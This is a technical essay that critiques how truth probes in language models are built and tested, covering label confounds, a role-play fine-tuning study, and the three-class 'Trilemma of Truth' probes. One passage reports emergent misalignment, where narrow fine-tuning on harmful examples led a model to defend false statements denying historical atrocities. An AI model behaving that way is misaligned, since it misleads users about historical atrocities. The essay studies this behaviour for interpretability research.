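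Combining sources introduces differences in style and length. For the two summarisation datasets, Liu and colleagues kept the datasets' correct summaries and had GPT-4 write incorrect ones, which it could make about five words longer. A probe could then separate the two by author or length. On XSum, one of these datasets, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 64% to 90% when XSum was added to the training data, which may partly reflect such a cue. The cue probably doesn't explain the transfer to new tasks, because the mean-difference probe averaged 69% on the four test datasets with false answers by GPT-4 and 72% on the four whose false answers came with the dataset.

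Adding frames keeps the labels balanced if the program writes the true and the false sentence about each city in the same frame. Neither the frame nor its length then predicts the label. But sentences in different frames no longer line up token by token, which makes activation patching between them harder, and the differences between frames can again hide truth in a plot of the top principal components. The correlation between truth and likelihood may also differ between frames, so the program would have to measure it for each one. Some wordings also change the claim. "Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "Sevastopol is governed by Ukraine" come from the same row, but the country column can't supply the label for both.

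## What the table's labels leave undetermined

A generator's labels record what is true in the world, but a truth probe is meant to detect what the language model represents as true. The labels can fail to capture this in two ways. On simple facts, labeling sentences by any of several other properties would produce the same labels as truth. The model may also never have learned the fact in a row, in which case the label doesn't describe anything in the model.

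### True, widely believed and easy to check

The statement "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is also uncontroversial, widely believed and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they do not try to separate truth from these properties. They claim to have separated it only from how likely a statement is to appear in a model's training text.

Suppose an activation contains one number for truth and one for common belief, each +1 or −1. On a city table the two always agree, so true sentences lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only truth and one with weights (0, 1) uses only belief, but both score true sentences 1 and false ones −1, as does any probe whose weights add up to 1. Adding rows would not distinguish these probes, because every new sentence would lie at one of the same two points.

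Negated copies separate truth from association, but not from common belief, because "The city of Paris is not in Italy." is both true and widely believed. Number comparisons and sentences with "and" have the same limitation. Only rows on which truth and belief disagree, such as a falsehood that most people accept, can distinguish the two. Marks and Tegmark exclude such rows by restricting their data to uncontroversial statements.

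### Falsehoods that people used to believe

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* contains rows of this kind. It trains a logistic regression probe on 800 true and 800 false sentences from Marks and Tegmark's sets, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the main model. It then scores statements matched to 15 characters: ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as an Athenian chronicler. Another language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for each character. One of Darwin's false beliefs is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

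| Statements | True today | Accepted in the character's time | Average truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting truths | yes | yes | +0.41 |
| Believed falsehoods | no | yes | −1.10 |
| Rejected falsehoods | no | no | −0.97 |

If past belief raised the probe's score, the believed falsehoods would score well above the rejected ones. They score slightly lower.

The study also trained a probe to tell believed falsehoods from rejected ones, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's, with a cosine of −0.003, compared with about 0.023 for two random directions. This is weaker evidence than the average scores, for two reasons. Ying and colleagues showed that an ordinary cosine can make related probes look unrelated. Also, the instructions for writing believed falsehoods suggested superseded scientific theories and wrong medical ideas, while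 those for rejected ones asked for a mix that included made-up historical events. A probe could reach 95% by recognising the kind of claim, and its direction would then have little to do with belief.

The result rules out that the truth probe detects what people believed in the past, but it could still detect what people believe now. Every statement labeled false here is false by modern consensus, so truth and current opinion agree on all of them. Testing the probe on popular misconceptions would distinguish truth from what most people believe today, but no test could distinguish it from what everyone believes, including experts, because no one would know the correct labels.

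The study's probe may track coherence or likelihood. Believed falsehoods sound plausible in a way that false city sentences don't, so the probe may respond to a different property in them. It was trained on bare sentences and scored on sentences in a chat format. On held-out sentences from Marks and Tegmark's sets in that format, it had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of the Llama model but was at chance at layers 24 to 30. The appendix that reports the cosine and the average scores doesn't name a layer, but the probe probably worked at the one used, since the scores separate true statements from false ones.

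### A fixed label and a changing model

The aether sentence keeps its "false" label even when the model changes, but a reading of the model should change with it. The study tested this by training models to play the characters. On the study's scale, the average false training sentence scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

Fine-tuning the Llama model on 300 answers written as Darwin made it present itself as Darwin 98% of the time, but raised the score of falsehoods Darwin believed by only 0.05, to 0.43. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", the model stood by these falsehoods 14% of the time and by lasting truths 65% of the time. By both measures, the model did not treat Darwin's errors as facts.

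The study compares this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Here the probe's scores for false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise their perpetrators rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false statements in a wider test. The probe's score therefore depends to some degree on the model, not only on the sentence. But the link is weak for individual statements. Among the models that played characters, the correlation between a statement's score and whether the model defended it was 0.21.

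Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction, leaving it with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 to the original, so the study trained a new probe on the changed model. Training it on the table's labels again assumes that the changed model still agrees with the table. This is reasonable for city locations, and the original probe gave shifts at least as large as the new probe's.

Most of the 0.43 was there before the fine-tuning. The probe places these falsehoods more than a third of the way from false to true, possibly because the model is less confident about them than about which country a large city is in.

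### Rows the model has never learned

"The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if a model has never learned anything about Bissau, its activations can't contain that judgement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use this example to argue for three classes instead of two. A statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports it, false if that knowledge sufficiently supports its negation, and "neither" if it sufficiently supports neither one.

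They built three sets, each about half affirmative and half negated.

| Set | Source of the table | Frame | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | GeoNames | The city of [city] is (not) located in [country]. | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 |
| Medicines | DrugBank, a drug database | [drug] is (not) indicated for the treatment of [disease]. | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 |
| Words | WordsAPI, a dictionary | three frames, such as "[word] is (not) a synonym of [word]." | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 |

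The neither statements are about things that don't exist, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." To invent a name, a program cuts real names into overlapping pieces of two or three letters and counts which piece follows which:

P(next piece | current piece) = times the next piece follows the current one / times any piece follows it.

If "bi" follows "ab" in three of ten cases, the program continues "ab" with "bi" 30% of the time. The results look like real names because they have the same letter patterns. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then removed names that exist. Of 500 invented cities, 310 were absent from GeoNames, and 219 of those also passed a web search that excluded any name within one or two letters of a real city. The program paired these 219 cities at random with 138 invented countries.

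The program could label some true statements about medicines "false". If DrugBank describes a drug's uses in several sentences, the program keeps only the first, so it could pick a disease from a later sentence as a "wrong" disease for the same drug.

### What two-way probes do with invented cities

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared six methods on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters:

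- asking the model to choose among numbered answers,
- three two-way probes on the last token (the mean difference, TTPD from Bürger and colleagues, and a classifier based on principal components),
- a three-way support vector machine on the last token, which is a linear classifier that puts its dividing line as far as possible from the nearest examples, and
- their own method, sAwMIL, which uses every token.

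A two-way probe has no output for "neither", so conformal prediction was added to provide one. This method compares a new sentence's score with the scores of a calibration set of other labelled sentences, and drops a label if the new sentence fits it worse than about 90% of the calibration sentences with that label. Suppose 90% of true calibration sentences score above 1, and 90% of false ones score below −1. A new sentence that scores 2 keeps only the label "true", while one that scores 0.3 keeps no label and counts as neither.

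At layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe separated true from false city sentences well, but it confidently scored most sentences about invented cities as "true" or "false", when they should have scored in between. The 90% guarantee doesn't cover these sentences because it holds only for sentences like those in the calibration set, which had no "neither" statements for the two-way probes. A two-way probe's training doesn't determine how it scores other kinds of sentences, so a researcher who treats a confident score as a sign that the model knows a fact will make mistakes.

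sAwMIL starts from the observation that "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the next word. It treats a sentence as a bag of tokens. A first classifier finds the tokens that best distinguish, for example, true sentences from all others. The method then labels those tokens positive and all the other tokens negative, and trains a second classifier on the whole collection. Three such probes, one for each class, feed a final step that turns their scores into probabilities. sAwMIL scored higher than the support vector machine in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and set, and both did much better than the two-way probes.

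The comparison favours the three-way methods, which trained on invented names labelled "neither", while the two-way probes had to recognise such names without having trained on any. A large gap was to be expected, and it doesn't show that the two-way probes had the wrong direction for telling true from false.

Asking the models was not an easy substitute, because many overused one answer and small changes in the instructions sometimes changed the scores a lot. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad expected the two models with extra biomedical training, out of 16, to stand out on the statements about medicines, but the largest chat models scored best.

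### Are true and false opposites?

If truth lay along a single line, the direction for "true" would be the exact opposite of the direction for "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with the effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a set of vectors spans. For two vectors, it is 1 if they lie on one line and 2 if they are equally long and at right angles. The effective rank was 1.73 for the support vector machine and 1.93 for sAwMIL. They conclude that models represent true and false as related concepts, not as opposites.

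The way they trained the probes could produce this result by itself. Suppose that the first number in an activation is truth, and the second is whether the names are familiar. True sentences lie at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1), and invented ones at (0, −1). Truth lies on a single line here. With equal numbers of each class, the arrow from the average of the other two classes to "true" is

(1, 1) − (−0.5, 0) = (1.5, 1),

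and the arrow for "false" is

(−1, 1) − (0.5, 0) = (−1.5, 1).

The two probe directions have a cosine of −0.38, far from −1, and an effective rank of about 1.9. Both partly reflect whether a name is familiar, because both probes have to exclude the invented names. The effective rank near 2 could therefore mean that truth has two dimensions, or that it has one and the probes also use an unrelated signal such as familiarity. Bürger and colleagues' polarity directions are separate evidence for a second dimension, because they came from real facts stated with and without "not".

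### What the intervention measured

To find out whether the directions affect a model's output, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation just before the last part of a statement, such as "Latvia". They pushed it forwards and then backwards along a probe's direction, and recorded how the log-probability of the right ending changed. They did the same for a random ending with as many tokens. The measure is

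effect = (right ending, forwards − backwards) − (random ending, forwards − backwards).

For example, suppose the two pushes change the right ending by +0.30 and −0.10, a difference of 0.40, and the random ending by +0.15 and −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The effect is then 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. They divide this by the variation that their statistical model leaves unexplained and take the absolute value, so a variation of 0.5 gives 0.4. They call the result the normalized interaction effect. It isn't the NIE that Marks and Tegmark used, and a value of 0.4 doesn't mean that the push closed 40% of a gap.

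The table gives the pooled results for a push of three standard deviations of the probe's scores.

| Direction | Effect | 95% interval | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, "true" | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| Support vector machine, "true" | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Mean difference | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 |

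The intervals for sAwMIL and TTPD overlap almost completely, so the experiment doesn't show that one is better than the other. The mean difference came last, although it had the largest effects in most of Marks and Tegmark's interventions. The size of the push may explain part of the gap. With the formula as written, doubling all of a probe's weights leaves its classifications unchanged but makes the push four times as large, because the direction vector and the spread of the probe's scores both double.

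The absolute value is a more serious problem, because a direction would count as much if pushing along it towards "true" made the right ending less likely as if it made it more likely. The random ending is also an easy comparison, since a direction that raised the probability of every country name would favour "Latvia" over random tokens without distinguishing it from "Estonia". A wrong country, which the generator already supplies for the false sentences, would be a stricter control.

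### Are invented names a fair stand-in for ignorance?

An invented name guarantees that the model has no facts about the thing, but it also differs from real names in other ways. "Staakess" probably splits into more and rarer tokens than "Riga", so a probe could learn to recognise odd names and never use a signal of missing knowledge. A probe could also memorise the invented cities. The 876 affirmative "neither" statements come to exactly four for each of the 219 invented cities, and the split into training and test data keeps each pair of names together, but not all the statements about each city. If the program assigned the pairs at random, with 55% in training, about nine in ten invented cities in the test set would also be in the training set, always with the label "neither".

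The label for a statement about an invented city is debatable. No city called Staakess exists, so one can reasonably call "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." false and its negation true. If a two-way probe labelled them this way, its confident answers would be defensible. Comparing its scores on the statement and its negation would show whether it labels them this way.

The opposite error is also possible, because the model may not know the facts in some real rows. Half of the cities are smaller ones chosen at random, and the medicines include PR-104, which a small model may know little about. Under Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition, a statement about an unknown drug is "neither" for that model, but the table labels it true or false. A probe that read the model's knowledge perfectly would then be marked wrong. sAwMIL's lowest score on its own kind of sentence was on the medicines,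 which fits this explanation, though the wrong labels or the subject itself could also be the cause.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their "neither" statements need checking against natural ones, and suggest using facts from after a model's training data ends, which would involve ordinary names. A generator could also pair an invented city with a real country, so that a probe couldn't rely on the last word being strange. These changes still wouldn't cover contested or ambiguous claims, which fit the definition of "neither" but are missing from the three sets.

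### Three tables and five frames

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier probes for picking up accidental features of their training data. Their own statements use five frames, all in English and all about a relation between two things, and the only negation is a plain "not". They chose simple sentences so that every statement has a clear truth value, and they list the narrowness as a limitation. In training, their method, sAwMIL, also relies on the frames to mark the tokens that complete each claim. The last slot of a frame always contains these tokens, but in ordinary text somebody would have to find them.

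Transfer between the sets is the main evidence that the probes don't depend on one frame. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. All three sets use invented names from the same kind of program, so a probe that only recognised such names would also transfer. The last row of the table gives the score this probe would get if it spotted every invented name and guessed between true and false for the rest, calculated from the number of statements in each class.

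| sAwMIL trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Spotting invented names and guessing | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Every probe beats the last row, so something about the difference between true and false also transfers. The margin is small for the probe trained on cities and tested on words (0.63 against 0.55) and large for the probe trained on words and tested on cities (0.90 against 0.42). The word set may be the best training set because it has three frames and the widest range of subjects. The scores are somewhat inflated because they use the best layer for each model and test set. Scoring the true and false statements separately would show how much of the transfer concerns truth.

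| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods that people once believed score no higher than ones they rejected | The truth probe doesn't track past belief | Whether it tracks truth or present-day consensus |
| The probe for past belief is almost at right angles to the truth probe (cosine −0.003) | The two probes use different information | Whether the probe for past belief reads belief or the kind of claim |
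| Playing a character hardly moves the truth scores, and emergent misalignment moves them more | Scores depend on the model and not only on the sentence | What the score says about a single statement (correlation with behaviour 0.21) |
| Two-way probes confidently label invented cities true or false | A confident score doesn't show that the model knows the fact | Whether "false" is a mistake for a city that doesn't exist |
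| The directions for true and false have an effective rank of 1.73 or 1.93 | Three-way training doesn't produce opposite directions | Whether truth has two dimensions, or one plus the familiarity of names |
| Steering effects of 0.439, 0.411 and 0.155 | The directions affect the right ending differently from a random one | Whether they favour the right ending, and whether they favour it over a plausible wrong one |
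| sAwMIL transfers between three sets, with scores of 0.62 to 0.90 | The sets share more than their frames | How much of the score comes from recognising invented names |
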